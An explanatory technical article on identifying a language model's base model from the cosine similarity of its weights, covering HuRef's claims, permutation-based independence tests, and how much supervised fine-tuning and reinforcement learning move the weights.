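# Identifying a language model's base model from the cosine similarity of its weights

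## What the test compares and how it is computed

Parameter cosine similarity (PCS) measures how closely the weights of two neural networks point in the same direction. Researchers use it to find out whether one language model descends from another. They put all of each model's weights into a single vector and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A score near 1 suggests that the models have a common origin, and a score near 0 suggests separate ones. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed PCS in *HuRef*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024.

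### Weights, pretraining and further training

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights are the adjustable numbers used to compute those probabilities, and most of them sit in matrices. One matrix turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. In every layer, attention matrices carry information between positions in the text, and feed-forward matrices then transform each position separately. A last matrix turns the result into probabilities. Some layers also add constants called biases, which usually count as weights. Different developers often use nearly the same architecture, so two models of the same design and size may differ in little except their weights.

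In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights, feeds the model a very large body of text, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, and any model whose training starts from its weights is its descendant. Two models are independent if their developers drew the random starting weights separately, even if the models were trained on the same text.

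Most models that people use have had further training, and the common kinds change the weights in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues the same training procedure on example prompts with good answers, usually for a short time. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and each update makes the better-graded answers more likely. In continued pretraining, the developer trains the model on more raw text, often billions to trillions of tokens, to teach it a new language or a specialty such as code.

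LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the base weights and learns a separate correction to some of the matrices, so that a matrix W becomes W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the developer trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Anyone comparing weights has to add BA to W first.

One model can go through several of these. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that began as Kimi K2.5, a base model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued pretraining it, mostly on code, then did a short phase of supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning that updated all its parameters. Composer 2 is still a descendant of Kimi K2.5 because its training started from Kimi's weights.

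### Why people want to know the base

The oldest motive for identifying a model's base is to enforce its licence. Developers often publish weights on conditions, such as no commercial use or credit to the original authors, and a developer who ignores the conditions can retrain the model a little and present it as new. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 case in which the team behind Llama3-V released a derivative of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without attribution, then acknowledged the violation and withdrew the model after public scrutiny. Weights can also be leaked without any licence. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model under the name Miqu, and the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a business partner had leaked it from Mistral's internal models.

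Whether a company discloses its base model can matter even when its use of that model is lawful. Cursor launched Composer 2 without naming Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, a user routed the product's network traffic through his own proxy and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5", and Cursor confirmed within hours that it had used Kimi. Moonshot said that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership. This settled whether Cursor had stolen the model, but not whether it had met the licence's attribution terms from the start. The user was lucky to find the identifier, because the previous version of the product had blocked this sort of interception.

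A descendant may also inherit flaws from its base model. In a joint report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the select committee on China found that American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is often hard to track. They also found that the models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. When the two committees' chairmen announced the inquiry, they alleged that such models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", Lokmat Times reported. The politicians' allegation was not a test result, and identifying a base model would not prove it. Identification would tell a buyer which model's known faults are worth checking for.

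Models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, can have a descriptive page called a model card, which can name the model's base in a metadata field. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted cards for only 67.04% of the models on the site and found them poorly standardised. Researchers who trace model families generally follow the metadata field from one model to the next, but the uploader fills it in, and a developer with a reason to hide the base can leave it blank or enter a false one.

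Honest developers also lose track of origins. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined models labelled as free to reuse and found that 95.8% of them lacked the full licence text. When a model did include the licence and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications built on it kept the notice. These figures don't measure how often a stated base is wrong, but they show how little of a model's history is passed on with it, which is a reason to look for evidence in the weights.

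### The parameter vector and the cosine

To build the parameter vector, one flattens every weight matrix and bias vector in the model into a row of numbers and joins the rows end to end. A model with seven billion parameters becomes a vector with seven billion entries. The rows can be joined in any order, but the order must be the same for both models, so that entry 5,000,000 in each vector comes from the same position in the network. The comparison requires this condition, called coordinate correspondence.

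For two parameter vectors A = (a₁, …, aₙ) and B = (b₁, …, bₙ), the score is

PCS(A, B) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖),

where ‖A‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²) is the length of A, and likewise for B. The numerator grows when large entries of the two vectors fall in the same places with the same sign. Dividing by the lengths keeps the result between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite.

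Zeng and colleagues' conference slides give a toy example that represents each model with six invented numbers instead of its billions of weights. LLaMA is the base model that Meta released in 2023. Alpaca and Vicuna are fine-tuned from it, while OpenLLaMA is an independent attempt to reproduce it from scratch. The slides list only the vectors; the cosines in the last column were calculated from them by hand.

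| Model | Six toy weights | Cosine with LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Alpaca | 0.99, 0.01, 0.98, −0.02, 1.03, 0.01 | 0.9997 |
| Vicuna | 1.01, −0.01, 0.99, 0.02, 1, −0.01 | 0.9999 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.01, 1, 0, 0.99, −0.01, −1 | 0 |

For Alpaca, the numerator has only three nonzero products, because LLaMA's second, fourth and sixth entries are zero. The products add up to 0.99 + 0.98 + 1.03 = 3.00. The squares of LLaMA's entries add up to 3, so its length is √3, or about 1.7321. Alpaca's squares add up to 3.002, so its length is about 1.7326. The product of the lengths is 3.0010, so the cosine similarity is 3.00 / 3.0010 = 0.9997.

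For OpenLLaMA, the remaining products are 0.01, 0 and −0.01, which sum to 0, so the score is 0 regardless of the vectors' lengths. Its vector is about as long as LLaMA's (1.726 against 1.732) and has entries of similar size, but in different positions. Real weights are much less tidy than this example, and we need a separate argument to explain why independent training should produce nearly a right angle across billions of entries.

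The cosine similarity between Alpaca and Vicuna is 0.9994, although neither is the other's base. They score high because both stayed close to LLaMA. The formula gives the same number whichever model comes first, so the score cannot identify either model as the parent.

Multiplying every weight of a model by the same positive constant c leaves the score unchanged. Each product in the numerator gains a factor c, the length of that model's vector gains the same factor, and the two cancel:

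PCS(cA, B) = c(A·B) / (c‖A‖ × ‖B‖) = PCS(A, B),

where A·B is short for the sum of products. Doubling the toy Alpaca makes the numerator 6.00 and the product of the lengths 6.0020, and the ratio is again 0.9997. The straight-line distance between the two vectors behaves quite differently. It starts at 0.045 and rises to 1.73 after the doubling, about as far as LLaMA lies from the origin. This is why the test uses the direction of the weights and ignores their overall size. The cancellation works only if the constant is the same everywhere, though. Doubling some matrices and leaving others alone does turn the vector.

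The test takes relatively little computation. A program can read the two models one matrix at a time and keep three running totals, one for the products of corresponding weights and one for each model's squared weights, so it never has to hold all of a model's weights in memory or run either model.

### From a score to a named base

Each score compares only two models. To identify a suspect model's base, an investigator computes the suspect's score with each candidate base and picks the candidate with the highest score, provided that score is above a cut-off chosen in advance. If no score is above the cut-off, the investigator concludes that none of the candidates is the base.

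The cut-off matters because one candidate always scores highest, even when the true base is missing from the list. If a suspect scores 0.003, 0.011 and 0.006 against three candidates, the second ranks first, but its score is too low to identify it as the base. Raising the cut-off reduces the risk of a false match (accepting an unrelated model) but increases the risk of a false miss (rejecting a real descendant). *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes both errors and adds that conclusions of this kind are generally probabilistic. In HuRef's first examples, almost any cut-off would have worked, because every descendant scored above 0.99 and every independent model scored below 0.02.

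Zeng and colleagues compared 51 descendants with 18 candidate bases and chose the highest-scoring candidate for each, which was the right base every time. This is limited evidence about PCS because they used HuRef's second score, which compares products of weight matrices, rather than PCS. The true base was also always among the 18, so they didn't need a cut-off.

The test requires both sets of weights in full. Mistral could make this comparison because it had its own model and could download the leaked one. The user who exposed Composer 2 could not, because he could reach the model only through Cursor's servers. Zeng and colleagues considered it unacceptable in many cases to require that parameters be revealed, and much of HuRef is about how to avoid this.

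The investigator needs little besides the two models' weights. They don't have to design prompts, interpret answers, or know what text either model was trained on. The base model's developer doesn't need to have planted a watermark, a hidden mark added deliberately for later recognition, so the test can apply to models released before anyone had thought of it. Xu and colleagues class methods of this sort as intrinsic fingerprinting, which uses evidence already present in the trained model. They judge that fingerprints taken from the weights are often harder to forge than those taken from behaviour.

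### HuRef's two claims

The argument for the test makes two claims, which Zeng and colleagues call sufficiency and necessity. They are easy to confuse, but either can be false while the other is true.

Sufficiency is the claim that a high score implies a shared base. If it is false, innocent developers will be accused because of the test. Zeng and colleagues write only that a high cosine "highly suggests" a common base. In support, they compared LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion parameters, with ten of its descendants and with four independent models of the same size. Only the four independent models test this claim, since an unrelated pair with a high score would refute it. Four is a small number for a rule meant to cover every pair of models, so the claim depends heavily on whether there is a general reason for unrelated models to score low.

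Necessity is the claim that a descendant which still works must keep a high score. If it is false, the test will miss real descendants. The ten descendants are evidence for necessity, although Zeng and colleagues present them under sufficiency, because ordinary further training barely changed the direction of their weights. To imitate a developer trying to hide a model's origin, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on Alpaca's data with an extra term in the training objective that pushed the cosine with the base towards zero. As the score dropped, the model's performance on standard benchmarks fell to roughly the level of guessing.

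The experiment shows only that one way of forcing the score down by training ruined one model, and a gentler method might do less damage. This is weaker evidence than the word "necessity" suggests. Taken literally, the claim of necessity is false. HuRef shows that reordering a model's hidden units along with their connections breaks coordinate correspondence and lowers the score without changing any output. This leaves a narrower claim, that a developer who only trains a base further, without rearranging its weights, will find it hard to move far from the base's direction and still have a useful model.

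## Why independently trained models score near zero

HuRef's sufficiency claim depends on there being a general reason for unrelated models to score low. Part of the reason is that two directions picked at random in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

### Random directions in billions of dimensions

Suppose B is fixed and A has length 1 and points in a random direction, with all directions equally likely. Rotating both vectors together doesn't change the angle between them, so we can rotate them until B lies along the first axis. The cosine between the vectors is then A's first coordinate. The squares of A's n coordinates add up to 1 and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/n. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine averages 0, and its standard deviation (its typical distance from that average)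 is 1/√n.

The standard deviation is 0.1 with 100 weights, 0.001 with a million, and roughly 0.000012 for LLaMA-7B, which has about 6.7 billion. The four independent models that Zeng and colleagues compared with LLaMA-7B all scored far above that. The last column below is calculated from the formula, not taken from their paper.

| Model | PCS with LLaMA-7B | Standard deviations above zero |
|---|---|---|
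| InternLM | 0.0028 | about 230 |
| Baichuan | 0.0083 | about 680 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.0116 | about 950 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.0151 | about 1,240 |

These scores are tiny compared with the descendants' scores of 0.99 and higher, but they are much too large to come from random directions. A p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the two models were independent, and for LLaMA-2 the random-direction formula gives a p-value with more than 300,000 zeros after the decimal point. Zeng and colleagues class LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-7B as separately trained, and a better test, described below, finds no link between them, yet this p-value would imply that LLaMA-2 descends from LLaMA-7B. The geometry of random directions explains why unrelated models have low scores, but it shouldn't be used to calculate p-values.

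### Hidden units have no fixed order

Independently trained models score near zero even though their weights aren't random directions and developers train similar architectures on overlapping text for the same task. A large part of the reason is permutation symmetry, the freedom to reorder a layer's hidden units without changing any output.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is enough to show this. The first unit has input weights (2, 1) and output weight 1, and the second has input weights (−1, 2) and output weight 3. The output is

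f(x₁, x₂) = 1 × φ(2x₁ + x₂) + 3 × φ(−x₁ + 2x₂),

where φ is a fixed function that, let us say, turns negative numbers into zero. For the input (1, 1) the output is 1 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 6. Exchanging the two units only exchanges the two terms of the sum, so the output is the same for every input. The parameter vector, however, changes from (2, 1, −1, 2, 1, 3) to (−1, 2, 2, 1, 3, 1). The products of corresponding entries are −2, 2, −2, 2, 3 and 3, which add up to 6. Each vector has a squared length of 20, so the cosine is 6/20 = 0.3. A network can thus score 0.3 against a copy of itself that behaves identically.

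LLaMA-7B has 11,008 hidden units in each of its 32 feed-forward layers, and the random starting weights determine the order of those units in the trained model. If the developer had swapped units 5 and 900 in the starting weights, the usual training procedure would have produced the same model with those two units swapped. Every order is therefore equally likely, and a second developer's run gets an unrelated one. A random reordering of any number of items leaves one in place on average. Even if both runs learned exactly the same 11,008 units in a layer, the cosine would therefore compare nearly all of them with the wrong partner.

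Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, point out that the embedding dimensions can be rotated as well as reordered, provided the rest of the model compensates. They also explain why training keeps the arrangement set by random initialization. Moving the weights along one of these symmetries does not change the model's errors, so the gradient in that direction is zero and gradient descent does not move the weights that way.

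For rotations, this argument is exact only under idealised conditions. Adam, the usual training algorithm, scales each weight's update separately, which breaks the symmetry under rotation but not under reordering. Zhang and Goldstein expect the argument to hold approximately for Adam, and their method worked on models trained on trillions of further tokens. The same argument explains why a descendant stays aligned with its base: it starts with the base's arrangement, and ordinary training doesn't push it towards a different one.

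### What could lift the scores above zero

Some similarities remain after any reordering. In the toy network, the products from the input weights cancel (−2 + 2 − 2 + 2 = 0), so the total of 6 comes entirely from the output weights. Both output weights are positive, so their products are positive in any order.

Unrelated models could have a small positive cosine because their parameter vectors share a common part. Suppose that two vectors, A and B, are each the sum of a common part m and a private part, and that the private parts are at right angles to m and to each other. Then A·B = ‖m‖², and the cosine is ‖m‖² / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖). If A and B have equal length, the cosine is the common part's share of the squared length, so LLaMA-2's 0.0151 would correspond to a share of about 1.5%.

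Zeng and colleagues do not explain the excess. The normalisation gains may be the cause, though this is an inference. Before each attention and feed-forward step, a transformer rescales its internal vector and multiplies every dimension by a learned number, the gain. Developers usually start the gains at 1. If they stay positive, the gains of two independently trained models will look similar even though the models order their dimensions differently. LLaMA-7B has only about 266,000 gains, but they are large. If its other weights have a typical size of 0.02, their squares add up to about 2.7 million, and gains of around 0.4 would add about 43,000, or 1.6% of the total. That is about the size of the excess, but the weight and gain sizes used here are assumptions, not measurements. The gains may also be missing from the vector, which Zeng and colleagues describe as containing weight matrices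 and biases. And because InternLM's score is much lower, the effect cannot be equally large for every pair.

Results from smaller models fit the idea better. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer LLaMA-style models from different random starting weights, then trained them further on children's stories or code and compared them with one of the original models. Two unrelated pairs had PCS scores of 0.332 and 0.301, well above zero. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a width of 768 for similar 12-layer models. At that width, and with the same assumed weight size, gains of 1 would make up more than a quarter of the squared length. HuRef's second score, invariant-term cosine similarity (ICS), leaves out the gains and was only 0.012 and 0.026 for the same two pairs.

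The PCS that counts as "unrelated" depends on the models. In the same experiment, a real descendant further trained on code scored only 0.585, while the unrelated model trained on the same code scored 0.301. That gap is much smaller than the one between 0.99 and 0.02.

A shared recipe may also move scores away from zero. Among 28 models that Zeng and colleagues treat as independent, the average ICS was 0.0038, but some pairs scored much further from zero. OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B, two sizes of one model family from Meta, scored 0.463. GPT2-Large and Cerebras-GPT-1.3B scored 0.181, and Falcon-7B and Falcon-180B scored −0.111. These pairs have no PCS scores because PCS requires models of the same shape.

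### Runs that differ only in their seed

The cleanest test of whether the random start alone separates two models is to vary only the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws, including the starting weights. Zeng and colleagues trained four GPT-NeoX models with 350 million parameters each, using the same architecture, batches of text and settings but four different seeds. The six pairs scored between 0.021 and 0.024.

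These scores are also ICS, which, unlike PCS, is unaffected by reordering the hidden units. If the four runs had learned the same units in different orders, their PCS would have been low but their ICS would have been close to 1. Their ICS was close to 0, so the models seem to differ in more than the order of their units. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because ICS uses the embeddings of the rarest tokens, which Zeng and colleagues chose because training changes their embeddings least. In a new model, these embeddings probably remain close to their random starting values, which alone could make runs with different seeds look unrelated.

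### Models that share a seed

Two teams that run the same public training code with its default seed may start from identical weights, even if neither has seen the other's model. The resulting models are hard to classify because neither descends from the other, but they are not independent either, since their starting weights were not drawn separately.

A shared random initialization can remain detectable for a long time. Li and colleagues fed random token sequences to untrained models and found that the models already strongly preferred certain next tokens. In one test, the favourite came up 58.5 times as often as the most frequent token in a purely random draw. The favourite depended on the seed. A model with 1.2 billion parameters and seed 42 favoured token 23,062 at every input length they tried, and with seed 43 it favoured token 20,694. They traced the effect to the feed-forward layers,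 whose activation function treats positive and negative inputs differently and so pushes the internal vectors for all inputs towards a common direction, which the random weights determine. Attention strengthens this push by averaging over positions.

Tong and colleagues built a test on this. It feeds the same random inputs to two models, finds the output dimensions that score lowest on average in both, and checks whether each of those dimensions rises and falls on the same inputs in the two models. It then compares the correlations with those that random numbers would produce. For each of four seeds, the test linked the untrained model to the version trained on about 10 billion tokens, with every p-value below 0.01. When the seeds differed, the p-values stayed above 0.01, even though the trained models had seen the same text in the same order. The surviving correlation in the token preferences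 was only about 0.006, but the researchers could detect it by averaging over many inputs and tokens.

A test of this kind would therefore probably also link two models that share only a seed. Zhang and Goldstein accept this and count such models as related. Tong and colleagues note that seeds have no clear copyright status, so such a link might not matter in a dispute over ownership. The PCS would depend on how far both runs had moved from their common start. In one run by Zeng and colleagues, the cosine between the weights at step 10,000 and those at step 60,000 was only 0.56, so a long pretraining run could greatly reduce the PCS between models that share a seed.

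### An exact test from reordered copies

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses permutation symmetry to compute p-values. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the two models' weights are statistically independent. This hypothesis holds whenever the developers drew the starting weights separately, even if one model was trained to imitate the other's outputs.

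If training could equally well have put model A's hidden units in any order, then a reordered copy of A is just as likely an outcome as A itself. A model B that has nothing to do with A should resemble the copies about as much as it resembles A. If B descends from A, it has inherited A's particular order, and A will resemble it more than the copies do. The test proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a measure of similarity, such as PCS, and compute it for A and B as they are.
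2. Make a copy of A with its hidden units in a random order, drawn separately for each layer, and with its embedding dimensions in a random order that is the same throughout the model. Move all connections along, so that the copy still gives A's outputs.
3. Compute the similarity between the copy and B.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T copies.
5. Count the copies that resemble B more than A does, breaking ties at random, add 1, and divide by T + 1. The result is the p-value.

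With 99 copies there are 100 similarities to rank, counting A's own. If the models are independent, A is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has exactly a 1% chance of coming first and getting a p-value of 0.01. As Zhu and colleagues note, the investigator can therefore set the rate of false matches directly by choosing the threshold. The test would not work on the toy network, which has only two possible orders. A close descendant would score almost 1 with the original and about 0.3 with the reordered copy, but the original would come first half the time even if the models were independent.

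This solves the problem with LLaMA-2's 0.0151. Anything two unrelated models share regardless of order, such as positive gains, raises the copies' scores as much as A's own. The copies' scores show where unrelated scores lie for this pair and how widely they spread, so neither has to be assumed.

Small p-values require a lot of computation. With T copies, the p-value can never be lower than 1/(T + 1), so a p-value of one in a million requires at least 999,999 copies, each of which needs a new comparison across billions of weights.

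Zhu and colleagues avoid the copies by using a different measure. They take one matrix from a feed-forward layer, in which each row holds the input weights of one hidden unit, and compute the cosine between every row in A and every row in B. An algorithm then pairs the rows one to one to maximize the total similarity. If B descends from A, each row should pair with the row in the same position. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random shuffle. The rank correlation between the positions of the paired rows measures how well the order agrees, and its distribution for random shuffles is known, so a formula gives the p-value. Because each layer can be shuffled separately, the layers' p-values are independent under the null hypothesis, and Fisher's method combines them into one by adding their logarithms. A second version compares the hidden units' activations on random text instead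 of their weights.

The p-values are exact only if A's random starting weights favour no hidden unit over another and its training treats all units alike. Standard training algorithms, including Adam, treat units alike, but a developer could break this condition by giving units different learning rates according to their position. The simple version of the proof also fails with dropout, which switches off random units during training, but Zhu and colleagues extend the proof to cover it and add that developers of language models now rarely use it.

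The test needs no assumptions about how B was trained, so A's developer can rely on a low p-value without trusting B's developer. If B's developer has shuffled its units, the test will probably miss the connection to A, but false positives won't become more likely. Both models must have the same architecture, although Zhu and colleagues offer another test, without exact p-values, for altered architectures.

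### Results on 21 models

Zhu and colleagues tried the method on 21 public models with the LLaMA-7B architecture: six separately trained bases and models derived from them. Of the 210 pairs these form, 69 are related, and all 69 had significant p-values under all three versions of the test. The table gives some of the comparisons with LLaMA-2-7B. The distance version uses the straight-line distance between the weights and 99 reordered copies, so its lowest possible p-value is 0.01.

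| Compared with LLaMA-2-7B | Related? | Distance | Matched weights | Matched activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | no | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | no | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Amber | no | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama-7B | yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The random-direction formula would have flagged the pair in the first row, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-7B, as related, but none of the three versions gives any evidence that they are. The p-values of the unrelated pairs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. A threshold of 0.01 would therefore flag one or two of the 141 unrelated pairs by chance, so an investigator who checks a suspect model against many candidates should use a stricter threshold.

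Training on the same data did not produce false alarms either. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the seven-billion-parameter OLMo architecture on the same dataset, using separate starting weights and a different data order. At four checkpoints between 100 million and 18 billion tokens, none of the exact tests gave a p-value below 0.05. That is a short run by current standards, but the proof doesn't depend on the length of training.

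In tests by Zhu and colleagues, straight-line distance also separated every related pair from the rest once they had ranked it against the reordered copies. Jiashu Xu and colleagues (2024) had argued that this distance is unreliable because some related models lie further apart than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the ranking helps because it puts distances from different pairs on a common scale.

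### How much a modest score can prove

A score is stronger evidence the further it lies from the scores unrelated models would produce, and for large models the range of those scores can be very narrow. With 11,008 hidden units, a rank correlation of 0.1 between the positions of paired rows in just one of 32 layers has a p-value below 10⁻²⁵, by the formula that Zhu and colleagues use.

Zhang and Goldstein get a similar result with a different method. They find the rotation that best aligns one model's embeddings with the other's, which should be close to the identity matrix for a direct descendant and random for an independent model. They measure this by summing the diagonal entries of the rotation matrix, after allowing for any reordering of the dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a perfect match gives a sum of 4,096. Their p-value is d! × exp(−t²/2), where d is the number of dimensions,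 t is the sum, and d! accounts for the search through all possible reorderings. For the same number of dimensions, t = 250, an average of only 0.06 per dimension, gives a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

Such numbers can't be taken literally, because a mislabelled file or a mistake in the code is far more likely than one in 10⁵⁰⁰. But they show how much evidence a fixed cut-off can discard. Tong and colleagues measured a PCS of 0.686 between CodeLlama-7B and its base, LLaMA-2-7B. They counted this as a miss because it fell below 0.8, the cut-off they used for all the similarity scores they compared. For the same pair, the matching test of Zhu and colleagues gave a p-value too small for the computer's ordinary number format.

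## Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and LoRA

Most descendants score close to 1 because fine-tuning changes the weights by only a small fraction of their length. A short formula relates the size of this change to the score.

### How far the weights must move to turn the vector

Let V be the base model's parameter vector and D the change that training makes, so that the descendant's vector is V + D. The relative displacement is r = ‖D‖ / ‖V‖, the length of the change divided by the length of the original. Suppose that D is at right angles to V, so that V·D = 0. The numerator of the cosine is then V·(V + D) = ‖V‖². By Pythagoras's theorem, the length of V + D is √(‖V‖² + ‖D‖²), or ‖V‖√(1 + r²). Dividing gives

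PCS(V, V + D) = ‖V‖² / (‖V‖ × ‖V‖√(1 + r²)) = 1/√(1 + r²).

| Relative displacement r | PCS with the base | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9999995 | 0.06° |
| 0.05 | 0.9988 | 2.9° |
| 0.24 | 0.972 | 13.5° |
| 1 | 0.707 | 45° |
| 1.73 | 0.5 | 60° |

For small changes, the score is about 1 − r²/2, where r is the length of the change divided by the length of the base's parameter vector. A change one-tenth as long therefore lowers the score about one-hundredth as much. Training would have to add a change 1.73 times as long as the base's parameter vector to lower the score to 0.5.

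The right angle between V, the base's weights, and D, the change from training, is an assumption. A change unrelated to V would be almost perpendicular to it, as random directions in billions of dimensions are to each other, but training doesn't change weights at random. Part of D may lie along V, and that part only lengthens or shortens the vector. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero, shortens it.

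When r is small, the cosine is high whatever the direction of D, so the assumption hardly matters. V + D is within r‖V‖ of V, so if r is less than 1, the angle between them is acute and its sine is at most r. The cosine is therefore at least √(1 − r²). At r = 0.05 the formula and this lower limit agree to five decimal places, and at r = 0.24 they give 0.972 and 0.971.

### Why fine-tuning keeps the displacement small

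At each step, Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate (Shiromani, 2026, *What a Weight Update Buys*). The developer sets this rate, which is often a few millionths in fine-tuning. How far a weight ends up from its starting value then depends on the number of steps and how often they move it in the same direction.

Over 600 steps at a learning rate of 0.000005, a weight that moved in the same direction every time would move by 0.003. If weights have a typical size of 0.02, that makes r = 0.15. If each step went up or down at random, the weight would typically end up only √600, or about 24, steps from where it began. That is a distance of about 0.00012, which makes r = 0.006.

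Shiromani ran supervised fine-tuning with these settings on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and measured r = 0.0060. The estimate is this close partly by luck, because it relies on an assumed weight size, and it is off by up to a factor of two at the other two learning rates he tried. Still, the match suggests that most of the steps cancel each other out. The last column of the table follows from the displacement formula.

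| Learning rate | Steps | Displacement at the end | Implied PCS with the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 600 | 0.0013 | 0.999999 |
| 0.000005 | 600 | 0.0060 | 0.99998 |
| 0.000005 | 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.9999 |
| 0.00005 | 600 | 0.037 | 0.9993 |

Raising the learning rate a hundredfold increased the displacement about 28 times, while training for nearly 17 times as many steps increased it less than three times. A developer who wants to move a model far from its base by ordinary fine-tuning will therefore get further by raising the learning rate than by training longer, but high learning rates are also more likely to damage the model.

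### Scores of fine-tuned models

The next table lists six of the ten LLaMA-7B descendants that Zeng and colleagues scored. Of the other four, two used LoRA and two, Chinese-LLaMA and Chinese-Alpaca, went through continued pretraining. The displacements come from solving the formula for r, which gives r = √(1/PCS² − 1), and they assume a perpendicular change.

| Model | Further training | PCS with LLaMA-7B | Implied displacement |
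|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | instructions with answers | 0.9991 | 0.042 |
| MedAlpaca | medical datasets | 0.9990 | 0.045 |
| WizardLM | complex instructions | 0.9989 | 0.047 |
| Koala | dialogues from the web | 0.9982 | 0.060 |
| Vicuna | about 125,000 conversations shared by users | 0.9980 | 0.063 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 5 million pairs of images and text | 0.9970 | 0.078 |

MiniGPT-4's implied displacement is nearly twice Alpaca's, although their cosine scores are almost identical. When the cosine is near 1, real differences show up only in the third or fourth decimal place, so displacement is better for comparing kinds of training.

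All six models share one base and date from 2023. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared eight newer base models with the "instruct" versions that the same developers had trained to follow instructions. The average cosine was at least 0.99 in every layer of every pair. These averages give each matrix and vector equal weight, so they are not quite PCS scores, but they support the same conclusion.

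An investigator can't simply look for identical files. Only 2 of the 339 tensors (the separate matrices and vectors that make up a model) were identical between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruct version, and both were small bias vectors. Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version had no identical tensors out of 291.

The displacement varied much more between these pairs than among LLaMA-7B's descendants. Wang's average was 0.006 for Mistral-7B v0.3, 0.045 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.156 for Llama-3.2-1B. An earlier Mistral release, v0.1, had moved by 0.140, so the training recipe seems to matter at least as much as the model family. The largest average was 0.61, for the instruction-tuned version of the first Gemma model with two billion parameters. If that held for the whole vector, the PCS would be about 0.85. But this average counts small vectors, such as normalisation gains, as much as large matrices,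 so the whole vector may have moved less.

Shiromani's figures for the whole vector also fall outside HuRef's range. Supervised fine-tuning moved Olmo-3-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, by 0.150 in one version and 0.162 in another, which implies PCS scores of 0.989 and 0.987. An investigator who set the cut-off at 0.99, based on HuRef's first examples, would miss both. Both scores are still far above the 0.02 or less that HuRef's unrelated models scored, so a lower cut-off would not produce false matches in a case like this.

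### Reinforcement learning

Zeng and colleagues state that the direction of the weights also remains stable after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but none of the ten models with a published PCS was trained this way. Beaver is the only LLaMA-7B descendant they describe as having had this training, and they report only its ICS, 0.9997. Studies from 2025 and 2026 directly measure how much reinforcement learning changes the weights.

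In the released models that Shiromani examined, reinforcement learning moved the weights by 0.0005 to 0.0015 of their length. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a related method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, moved them by 0.0004 to 0.0014. These changes imply a PCS above 0.99999 between the model before and after such a stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports similarly small changes from reinforcement learning on all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model, about 0.0011 for the feed-forward and attention matrices and 0.0003 for the embeddings.

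Weights seem to stay close to the base model's even in longer runs. *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) analysed a model after more than 3,000 updates of reinforcement learning. The singular values of its matrices, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, had shifted by about 0.0001 of the weights' length. That shift was about 3% of the total change, which implies that the weights moved by about 0.003 of their length overall. *PRISM* (2026) tracked two models over 960 steps and found that most of the change built up in the first 200 to 400 steps and then levelled off.

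When a model goes through both kinds of training, its score therefore depends almost entirely on supervised fine-tuning. The instruct version of Olmo-3 moved by 0.162 in supervised fine-tuning, then by 0.0009 in DPO and 0.0011 in reinforcement learning. Even if all three changes pointed in the same direction, they would add up to 0.164, and the PCS with the base would still be about 0.987.

#### Is the small change a property of reinforcement learning?

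*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compared variants of Qwen3-14B and found that reinforcement learning had changed the weights about as much in total as supervised fine-tuning had. This result suggests that reinforcement learning does not inherently make small changes to the weights.

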